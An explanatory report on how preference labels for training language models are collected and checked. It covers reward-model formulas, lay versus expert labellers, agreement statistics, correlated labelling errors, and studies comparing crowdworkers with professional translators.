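# Expert and Lay Labellers for AI Preference Data

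## Preference labels, reference labellers and measures of agreement

Preference data are records of which of two answers a person judged better. Developers of the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude collect them because many requests, such as one for a tactful letter of condolence, have no answer that a program can check. The judgements guide the model's training, so the model can learn an error that labellers make often enough. Developers and researchers therefore check their labellers, human or machine, against reference labels from people they regard as experts. They disagree about whether those people should be specialists in the subject, specialists in language or simply careful readers, partly because different papers use the same words differently.

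### From a comparison to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it and a label that marks the better answer. The answers may come from the same model or from different ones. For *EstLLM* (2026), a project on language models for Estonian, 74 computer science undergraduates each compared 24 pairs of short conversations, shown side by side. The researchers hid the models' names and randomised the order of the answers for each comparison, so that a student's tendency to favour the left-hand answer would not favour one model. They collected the labels to rank models rather than train them, but the procedure for collecting training data looks much the same.

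Some interfaces also ask how strongly a labeller prefers one answer over the other. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which ran from "A much better" to "B much better" with no option for a tie, and a five-point scale that allowed one. Most developers then reduce each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, which discards the extra detail. On a scale without a tie, a labeller who sees no difference still has to pick an answer, and after the reduction that arbitrary choice looks the same as a firm judgement.

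The case for comparisons, as Lambert puts it, is that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. This is easy to accept for his example, a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, but less obvious for two answers about drug doses.

The usual next step is to train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. Its basis is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

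$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a one-point lead gives 0.73 and a three-point lead gives 0.95. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores.

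The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. Training adjusts the model until the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the model already scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, this loss is 0.13 and training changes the scores little. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's.

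The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose that 100 people label the same pair and 70 of them choose a fluent answer that contains a factual error. The best-fitting scores put that answer ahead by $\ln(70/30)$, about 0.85 points. A reward model that gives these scores has learnt the labellers' preference accurately, even though it scores the answer with the error higher.

The formula also assumes that a single number can capture everything people like about an answer. Lambert objects that this number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, and that on complicated questions people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

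Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still describes this as the standard approach, alongside newer methods that train the language model on the pairs directly. Some reward models write a critique before giving a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open set of human preference data, reports experiments with both these and Bradley–Terry reward models. Methods that skip the reward model still need preference labels, so the choice of labeller matters either way.

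### Lay labellers, language experts and domain experts

A lay labeller judges answers without training in their subject or in language. Most lay labellers are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. They are suited to prompts such as "Suggest a film for a rainy afternoon with a seven-year-old", because anyone who has spent such an afternoon can say which of two suggestions is better.

A language expert is someone trained in language itself, such as a linguist, professional translator, editor or writer. For example, a labeller might compare two responses to the prompt "Translate the opening of this story into English and keep the narrator's irony." A literary translator can read the original and see which response lost the irony, whereas a lay reader of English sees only that both read pleasantly.

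A domain expert has training in the subject, such as a physician, lawyer, scientist or programmer. For example, a physician or pharmacist can judge answers to "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for a headache?" because they know that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding. If one answer calmly permits the combination and another calmly warns against it, a labeller can't choose between them by how well they are written.

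Whether someone is an expert or a lay labeller depends on the prompt. The physician is a lay labeller for the translated story, and the translator is one for the warfarin question. Some people fall in between. The Estonian students had no training in language, but their studies presumably helped on the mathematics prompts, where they had to judge correctness.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers on language processing reported their labellers between 2018 and 2025, places such people at its middle level. Its top level includes trained linguists, medical professionals and legal experts. A separate class covers tasks that need no special knowledge, such as a binary preference judgement on everyday content. The film prompt fits that class well enough, but much of what people ask a chatbot is not everyday content in this sense.

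Some studies use "expert" strictly. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), a study of low-quality machine prose, hired language experts, namely copy-editors and writers with 15 to 30 years of professional experience. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), the domain experts were 73 people with a background in software, who labelled their preferences between pairs of short Python programs on a six-point scale.

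Other papers use "expert" more loosely, especially when the expertise is in language. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), which studies text that mixes two languages, reports its labellers' "language expertise" by stating that nearly all were native speakers. *MENLO* (2025), which covers the quality of answers in 47 languages, used "expert annotators" who had passed a screening and a 30-minute language interview and then received close training on the task. This goes beyond fluency, but the training covers one project's guidelines and does not make someone a translator or an editor. *Rethinking Annotation* (2022) defines a "non-expert" as someone without expertise in language-processing tasks or in labelling, so an experienced court interpreter could count as one.

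From here on, this report uses "language expert" only in the strict sense, so being a native speaker is not enough. If every fluent reader counted as a language expert, most crowdworkers would too, leaving no lay group for the central comparison.

### Two meanings of "expert baseline"

An "expert baseline" can be a set of reference labels or a score. In the first sense, experts label some items and researchers compare everyone else's labels with theirs. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language in TED talks, researchers scored both human labellers and language models on their agreement with a senior linguist's labels. *MENLO* similarly used one expert per language to check labels from an outside vendor.

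In the other sense, the baseline is how well experts do on a test, and the question is whether a model reaches that level. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compares models with human experts on labelling tasks from three specialist domains and concludes that the models still perform worse than the experts.

Experts' own scores are easily confused with the reference labels experts provide. Scoring experts requires an answer key. If a laboratory result or a passing program settles the answer, experts can be wrong like anyone else. If the key consists of experts' opinions, an expert's score only measures how often that expert agrees with the others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts sometimes disagreed for good reasons, and the paper argues against treating their labels as the truth. It instead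 compares the agreement among the experts with the agreement between experts and models or crowdworkers. Below, "expert baseline" means reference labels unless the text specifies experts' own scores.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

All of these comparisons need a measure of how often two labellers give the same label. The simplest is percent agreement, the number of items with matching labels divided by the total number of items. It does not correct for agreement by chance. Kraus and Kroll (2025) note in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that two people who label at random between two options will still agree about half the time.

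Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. $p_e$ is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items to which the first labeller gave that label multiplied by the share to which the second labeller gave it.

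Suppose two labellers judge 100 pairs and agree on 80. If each picks A half the time, chance agreement is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$ and kappa is $0.30/0.50 = 0.60$. If each picks A 90% of the time, chance agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ and kappa is $-0.02/0.18 = -0.11$.

| | Each picks A half the time | Each picks A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 | 80 |
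| Both pick B | 40 | 0 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

The counts in the right-hand column show why the value is negative. The two labellers each picked B ten times, but never for the same item, so all their agreement was on the popular label.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one rating scale, although the raters gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 in subsets where one labeller chose the same label every time. Kappa is zero in such cases because observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

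Researchers disagree about what to do with these cases. Kraus and Kroll recommend chance-corrected coefficients in place of percent agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares language models as safety judges, reports both, on the ground that corrected measures can be misleading when one label dominates. Another option is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. Its value for the right-hand column of the table is 0.76, which suggests better agreement even though the two labellers never agreed on a single B. Reporting percent agreement and kappa together with the share of each label is more informative than reporting any one coefficient.

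For preference pairs, kappa also depends on how the label is recorded. Suppose A in the right-hand column stands for the stronger of two models. The same judgements could instead be recorded as "left" or "right", with the order random for each pair but the same for both labellers. The labellers would still agree on 80 pairs, but each side would win about half the time, and kappa would rise from −0.11 to roughly 0.60. The low figure measures more narrowly whether the labellers can pick out the particular pairs on which the weaker model did better.

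Kappa handles two labellers who have both labelled everything. Large datasets seldom look like that, and for them the usual choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, writes in terms of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works for any number of labellers and allows missing labels. In a survey by Kraus and Kroll, 80 people each judged ten of 50 questions, so each question had about 16 answers, from a set of people that varied between questions. Alpha was 0.21.

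Alpha and kappa can differ even when two labellers have labelled every item, because kappa estimates chance agreement from each labeller's own label frequencies, while alpha pools the labels. If one labeller picks A 90% of the time, the other 70%, and they agree on 80 of 100 pairs, kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, calls the two equivalent for two labellers with complete data. That is nearly right for the table, where alpha also comes to 0.60 and −0.11.

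Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others. A common choice is to weight them by squared difference, so on a six-point preference scale from 0 to 5, a disagreement between 0 and 5 counts 25 times as much as one between 2 and 3. But 2 is a slight preference for A and 3 a slight preference for B, so the two ratings become opposite labels when the scale is reduced to chosen and rejected. An alpha calculated on the full scale may therefore not describe agreement on the labels that train the model.

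Handbooks also offer guidance on interpreting these numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, gives 0.6 as the generally acceptable level for kappa.

### Agreement without correctness

All of these measures compare labellers with each other rather than with the right answer, so accurate and inaccurate labellers can get the same score. If two labellers each choose the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. Two labellers who independently choose the *worse* answer 80% of the time also agree on 68%. If labels A and B are equally common, kappa is 0.36 in both cases.

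James also distinguishes reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which is measuring the right thing. Labellers can agree because the guidelines are too simple, or disagree because the question is one on which sensible people differ. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of a UCLA research team that sorted television programmes by level of violence and worked hard to make its labellers agree. The labellers did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

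The danger is greater with the warfarin question, because the labellers would have no odd result to notice. Ten lay readers may all prefer the answer that permits ibuprofen if it is friendlier and clearer. Percent agreement is then 100%, and adding ten more readers with the same gap in their knowledge would not change it. This is a systematic error shared by the labellers, and experts can make such errors too. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely and still amplify a common bias.

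## When many lay labels can replace one expert label

Adding lay labellers can correct unrelated mistakes, because correct votes usually outnumber each mistake, but it cannot correct an error that all the labellers share. The case for cheap lay labels therefore depends on labellers making unrelated mistakes.

### The arithmetic of majority votes

Suppose that five people label the same preference pair. Each picks the better answer with probability $p$, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right when at least three of the five are right, which has probability

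$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three people are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. If $p$ is 0.7, the terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so five labellers who are each right 70% of the time produce the right label about 84% of the time.

Suppose that one answer has a flaw that lay readers cannot see and that makes it more attractive, such as calmly saying that it is fine to take ibuprofen with warfarin. If each reader is right only 40% of the time, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five out of five are right are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010. The majority label is therefore right about 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reader.

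Both results are cases of the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. As *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) summarises it, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows, provided that each voter is better than chance and votes independently. In the 40% case, the votes are independent but each voter is worse than chance, which is why the majority is so reliably wrong.

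Real datasets mix pairs that lay readers can judge with pairs they cannot. The last column of the table is for hypothetical labellers who are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 70%, the same as in the first column of results.

| Labellers per pair | Right 70% of the time on every pair | Right 40% of the time on every pair | Mixed pairs, average 70% |
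|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 79% |

On the mixed pairs, the majority vote's accuracy peaks at about 80% and then declines towards 75%, because larger groups are more likely to choose the wrong answer on the flawed pairs. A developer who knew only that labellers average 70% accuracy would expect 98% from a majority vote of 25 labellers and get 79%. Across the whole dataset, the labellers' errors are no longer independent, because they cluster on the same pairs.

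A formula from survey statistics turns such clustering into a number of "effective" votes. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between labellers' errors, $n$ labellers are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten labellers are worth 3.6, and no number of labellers is worth more than $1/\rho$, or five.

The best recent measurements concern LLM judges, language models that label in place of people. Kohli gave nine of them 1,000 pairs of sentences and had them decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates.

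Kohli also made a rough estimate for people, drawing ten labels at a time from the 100 that crowdworkers had given each item. Across three datasets, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That is higher than the result for the models, but it is probably an overestimate. Kohli took the majority choice of the same 100 people as the correct answer, so an error that most of them shared would count as correct.

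Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found much the same on preference pairs, where ten LLM judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. They also tested three much stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs in one test set, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made fewer mistakes than the weaker judges, but their mistakes were more likely to fall on the same pairs. The study tested no people, so it doesn't show whether a panel of physicians with the same training would behave similarly.

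### What each kind of error does to a reward model

A reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so it partly averages out random labelling errors even when each pair has only one label. This averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, which skew the labels on similar pairs in the same direction.

Suppose that careful labellers would prefer answer A with probability $p$, and that a lapse of attention reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The share of labels for A becomes

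$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$$

If one label in five flips, a pair with a true score gap of three points gets 77% of its labels for the better answer instead of 95%, and the gap that best fits those labels shrinks to 1.2 points. A one-point gap shrinks to 0.57. Even when the choice is obvious, no more than 80% of the labels can favour the better answer, so the fitted gap cannot exceed $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39 points.

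The better answer still gets the higher score, though, and a developer can make up for the lost precision with more data. When the two answers are close, reaching the same precision takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at this flip rate.

More labels do not correct systematic error, because they only measure the wrong preference more precisely. Taking a majority vote before training increases the error. If lay readers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time, single labels give the wrong answer a lead of 0.41 points. With five votes per pair, 68% of the majority labels favour the wrong answer and its lead grows to 0.77 points. With 25 votes, the lead grows to 1.7 points.

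The error also spreads to answers that nobody labelled. A reward model scores new answers by the features associated with preferred answers in its training data. If a confident tone is one of those features, the model scores confident answers higher, even where labellers could easily have judged the content. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards a confident tone. Random label flips don't favour any particular feature, so with enough data they don't create this bias.

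The same badly designed form can cause both kinds of error. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of preference pairs, and found six sources of unreliable labels. Some labels were plain mistakes. For example, one user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities, but the labeller chose an answer that went on about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

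Other unreliable labels came from pairs in which both answers were harmful, false or irrelevant. The form had no option for "both are bad", so labellers had to choose arbitrarily or go by an unimportant detail. Arbitrary choices only shrink the score differences, but choices based on an unimportant detail do more harm if many labellers go by the same one.

### Weighting labellers without reference labels

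A developer with several labels per pair can improve on a simple majority vote by giving more weight to more accurate labellers. If labellers err independently, and each is equally accurate whichever response is better, the best rule weights each vote by $\ln(a/(1-a))$, where $a$ is the labeller's accuracy. A labeller who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses gets zero. A labeller who is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for response A counts as mild evidence for response B.

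It is hard to estimate $a$ without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method for handling errors in patient records that researchers have since applied widely to crowdwork. In the usual version, the method first takes the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer. It then compares each labeller's answers with the provisional ones to estimate how often that person mistakes A for B and B for A. It uses these error rates to reweight the votes and recalculate how probable each answer is, then repeats the error estimation and reweighting until the estimates settle.

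This method works well against careless labellers. Someone who clicks at random disagrees with the others in no particular pattern, so the method soon gives their votes almost no weight.

When labellers share errors, the same procedure can underrate the most accurate one. Suppose four lay readers and one pharmacist label 100 pairs about medicines, 30 of which have a flaw that only the pharmacist can see. The lay readers are all wrong on those 30 pairs and all right on the other 70, while the pharmacist is right on all 100. The majority vote then matches the lay readers on every pair, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and the pharmacist's at 70%, the reverse of the true figures. In the next round it gives the pharmacist's votes less weight. Later rounds don't correct this, because the method can't tell from the labels whether the lay readers agree because they are right or because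 they made the same mistake.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that the method also has no term for the difficulty of an item, only a set of error rates for each labeller. A related model, GLAD, adds a difficulty term. This helps with pairs that split the labellers, but the 30 flawed pairs would not look especially difficult, because four out of five people agree on each of them.

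Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding labellers may never solve the problem of shared errors. In one of their constructions, every labeller is better than chance, but many of them sometimes make the same mistake at once. Any method that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence, and its error rate stays above zero however large the group becomes. In another example, two of three labellers tend to make the same mistakes. For one pattern of votes, the true probability of a particular answer is 3.8%, but a calculation that uses each labeller's true error rate and assumes independence gives 96.8%.

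The effects in practice are smaller but support the same conclusion. When Kohli replaced a simple majority vote with Dawid–Skene for the nine LLM judges, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. On another dataset, it rose from 88.7% to 89.5%.

Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted labels, which a developer can use to estimate each labeller's accuracy and find the mistakes that labellers share. If the pharmacist's labels were the reference for a random 20 of the 100 pairs, they would show that all four lay readers were wrong on about six of those pairs. But the developer has to know beforehand that the pharmacist is the one to trust.

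### An early test with crowdworkers

The best-known early evidence for lay labels comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). It collected ten labels for every item in five language tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website. All 21,690 labels together cost $25.82.

Only one of the tasks allowed a direct count of how many lay labellers equal one expert. In it, people rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions and scored how positive or negative each headline was overall. The paper's "experts" were six people who had rated the same headlines for an earlier research competition, so they may not have been language experts in the strict sense. The researchers correlated one expert's ratings with the average of the other experts, then did the same for averages of one to ten lay labellers.

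| Rating | One expert | One lay labeller | Ten lay labellers | Lay labellers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.444 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.759 | 0.530 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.201 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.418 | 0.689 | more than 10 |

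Averaged over all seven ratings, four lay labellers matched one expert. The number needed varied a good deal between ratings, and it was higher where a single lay labeller fell further short of a single expert. Two lay labellers were enough for anger, because experts agreed with one another hardly more than lay labellers agreed with them. The shortfall was largest for fear, where even ten lay labellers did not match one expert.

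The other four tasks had no comparable set of individual expert labels, so the researchers compared the pooled lay labels with whatever figures existed.

- **Word similarity.** Ten people rated how similar 30 pairs of words were, such as "boy" and "lad". Their average had a correlation of 0.952 with the reference scores, against 0.958 in an earlier study with ten participants.
- **Entailment.** Labellers judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 800 pairs. Ten votes gave 89.7% accuracy, slightly below the 91% and 96% agreement that experts had reached on parts of the same data.
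- **Order of events.** For 462 pairs of verbs, labellers said which event happened first. Ten votes gave 94% accuracy, but nobody had measured expert agreement on this simplified version of the task.
- **Word meaning.** For 177 uses of the word "president", labellers chose between the head of a company, the head of the United States and the head of another country. The majority disagreed with the reference label once, by nine votes to one, and the reference label turned out to be wrong.

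Snow and colleagues also tried weighting the votes, using each labeller's error rates measured against expert labels rather than the Dawid–Skene procedure. The weighting raised accuracy by about four points on entailment and 3.4 on the order of events. In each run they used expert labels for 95% of the items to weight the votes on the remaining 5%, so the test does not show how few expert labels would be enough.

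As a last check, the researchers trained a simple program to predict the emotion in a headline from its words. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one lay label per headline beat one trained on a single expert's labels. They suggest that each expert had a personal slant, while the lay labels came from several people whose slants partly cancelled out. This is plausible, but both programs predicted poorly, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.12.

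The results hold up well for the five tasks studied, but Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected to come naturally to untrained people, and none required knowledge of pharmacology or a second language. Their study shows that a handful of lay labellers can replace one expert when lay errors are mostly random. It could not show how often lay errors are mostly random when people judge chatbot answers, where the wrong answer may be better written.

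### Whether there is a right label

Yeh and colleagues found that treating each label as either right or wrong, as we have so far, often misdescribes preference data. They attributed 28% of disagreements between labellers to subjective prompts, 29% to people preferring different qualities in an answer and 37% to people setting different thresholds for the same quality. A labeller who prefers a direct answer and one who prefers a follow-up question can disagree even when both label accurately.

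Kraus and Kroll sort labelling tasks by how much of this disagreement to expect, using three types that Potter and Levine-Donnerstein proposed in 1999. *Manifest content* is visible on the surface, such as the number of times the name "Susan" appears in a document. *Latent pattern content* takes some judgement, but guidelines can define it well. An example is what a photograph shows, although some photographs are ambiguous. *Latent projective content* requires people to draw on their own background and beliefs, such as when they decide whether a remark is sexist.

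When two people count the Susans differently, at least one has made a mistake, and the researcher should find it. But Kraus and Kroll would keep both labels when people disagree about the remark, because the range of opinion is part of what the researcher wants to know. They accept that labellers can be careless on subjective tasks too, and recommend practice rounds, short sessions and pilot studies to reduce this.

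Their case study comes from a large technology company that was choosing between two classifiers to stop controversial questions from reaching a chatbot for business users. On 7,795 test questions, the first classifier flagged 87 and the second 1,052, with a kappa of 0.09 between them. To choose between the classifiers, the researchers ran the 80-person survey mentioned earlier, which had an alpha of 0.21. They picked 50 questions that only the second classifier had flagged and asked crowdworkers whether each called for a subjective or value-based answer. They selected fluent English speakers with a degree, from six mainly English-speaking countries, to resemble the product's users.

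Kraus and Kroll used the data despite its low alpha. They averaged the answers to each question, found that most averages leaned towards "yes", and recommended the stricter classifier. Someone who expected a single right label would have thrown the data away or rewritten the guidelines.

The choice of labellers makes sense here, since no specialist knows better what these users think. The recommendation is less secure, because participants said whether a question called for a subjective answer, not whether the chatbot should refuse it. A user might well think a question calls for a subjective answer and still want the chatbot to answer it. An alpha of 0.21 also cannot distinguish real differences of opinion from disagreement caused by haste.

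The three types describe how subjective a task is, but not how much a labeller has to know. The warfarin question has one right answer, like the count of Susans, but a lay reader can't find it on the page. To choose a labeller, the developer therefore has to decide whether the pair has a right label and, if so, whether a careful lay reader could see it. If such a reader could, several lay labellers will do, and Snow and colleagues' results suggest roughly how many. If there is a right label but lay readers can't see it, the developer needs an expert.

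If there is no right label, and the aim is to learn what users like, an expert may be the wrong reference. An editor who favours plain prose might prefer the shorter of two condolence letters, while most people who would send one prefer the longer, warmer letter. Their labels would look inaccurate when compared with the editor's, and a developer who replaced or retrained these labellers would end up with a model that suits editors rather than users.

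A majority vote can also misrepresent how users' preferences are split here. If 60% of users prefer the warmer letter and 40% the plainer one, taking the majority of 25 labels per pair leaves the plainer style with only about 15% of the final labels. Training on the individual labels keeps the split at 60 to 40.

Many prompts need both kinds of labeller. A pharmacist should decide whether each answer about ibuprofen is safe, but patients can better judge which of two safe answers they would understand.

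## Comparisons of lay labellers with translators, linguists and editors

A translation can read smoothly and still misstate the original, so translation is a good test of whether language experts see errors that other readers miss. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) uses human ratings to rank competing systems annually, and for years many of its raters were crowdworkers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate leading entries from the 2020 competition.

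### Errors that translators found

The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which raters identify individual errors instead of giving an overall score. They highlighted up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence, and gave each a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error, one that might mislead the reader, adds 5 points to the score, so lower scores are better. A minor error adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerns only punctuation, and a segment too garbled to analyse adds 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems.

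The material was 1,418 segments of English news translated into German and 2,000 segments of Chinese news translated into English. Each segment had ten translations, some by machines and some by people. Six professionals for each language pair split the work, and each translation received three ratings, over 100,000 in all. WMT's own raters had supplied less than one usable rating per segment.

To separate the effects of the raters and the rating scheme, Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and a second group of professionals rate the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. The table gives the rank of each human translation among the ten versions. WMT rated only nine of the Chinese–English versions.

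| Human translation | WMT raters | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English, first | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| English, second | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, whichever method they used. The two human translations into English lost 3.43 and 3.62 points per segment, while the best machine translation lost 5.03. WMT's crowdworkers had rated only one human translation, and ranked it last.

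Freitag and colleagues report a low correlation between the WMT and MQM scores for English–German and a negative one for Chinese–English. The Chinese–English correlation, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.7 with the single human translation included and about 0.3 for the eight machine systems alone. The crowdworkers could to some extent tell better machine systems from worse ones, but they badly underrated the human translator.

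The errors the professionals noticed were mostly mistranslated words and phrases. In German, machine translations lost about four times as many points to these errors as human translations did. WMT's Chinese–English crowdworkers had little chance of finding such errors because they never saw the Chinese text. They compared each translation with another English translation, so a good translation with different wording could look wrong.

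The paraphrased German translation, which linguists made by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, also ranked low. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. Its last place in the table is weak evidence for this, because WMT's English–German raters were a mix of researchers and translators. The 0–6 scale gives a fairer comparison, because crowdworkers and professionals both saw the English source. Crowdworkers still ranked the paraphrase fifth, while professionals ranked it third.

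The choice of raters mattered more than the choice of rating scheme. Professionals using the simple scale ranked the systems almost the same way as professionals marking errors, with one pair of neighbouring systems swapped in German and one tie in English. But on individual segments, the two methods had a correlation of only about 0.5. This second result is a concern for preference data, because each preference label applies to a single answer rather than an average over thousands of sentences.

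Automatic metrics, which are programs that usually score a translation by comparing it with a reference translation, also came closer on average than WMT's raters to the MQM ranking of the machine systems. Freitag and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The metrics averaged 0.64 for English–German and 0.44 for Chinese–English, while WMT's published ranks give 0.33 and 0.29 for the same systems. But like WMT's raters, the metrics were bad at recognising good human translations. When the researchers added the human translations, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16.

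All the texts were news, so raters needed to know both languages well and be able to spot translation errors, but they needed little specialist knowledge of any subject.

### Claims of human parity

In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their Chinese–English system had reached "human parity" on news. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored its output and professional translations, and the difference was not statistically significant. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, tested the claim with two professional translators and three bilingual language-processing researchers without translation qualifications. All five ranked human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence, and they could see the sentences before and after it.

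The comparison used 299 sentences originally written in Chinese. Scores calculated from the professionals' rankings were 2.25 for the human translation and 1.20 for Microsoft's, a significant difference. The untrained bilinguals' rankings produced scores of 1.32 and 0.94, and the difference was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 against 0.13. Both kappas are low, and the professionals' figure comes from only two people.

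Two sentences from elsewhere in the test set show what the professionals noticed. One was about a loft that "gets a cozy makeover". The human translation left out the loft and made it sound as if someone had improved the design of a factory building. Both professionals and two of the three untrained raters preferred Microsoft's version, and the third untrained rater rated the two equal. The other sentence advertised a talk on the history of a downtown library, and the human translation left out "history" and "downtown". Both professionals again preferred Microsoft's version, but two of the untrained raters saw no difference. It seems the professionals were reacting to lost meaning and would mark down a human translator for it too.

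Professional translators can also miss errors when they see too little of the text. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, asked professionals which of two translations was more accurate. On isolated sentences, the professionals chose Microsoft's machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human translation 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. On whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human translation 52%, which was significant.

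The extra text helped because raters could compare sentences. In one article, Microsoft's system called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who saw only the second sentence might have assumed that the name was correct.

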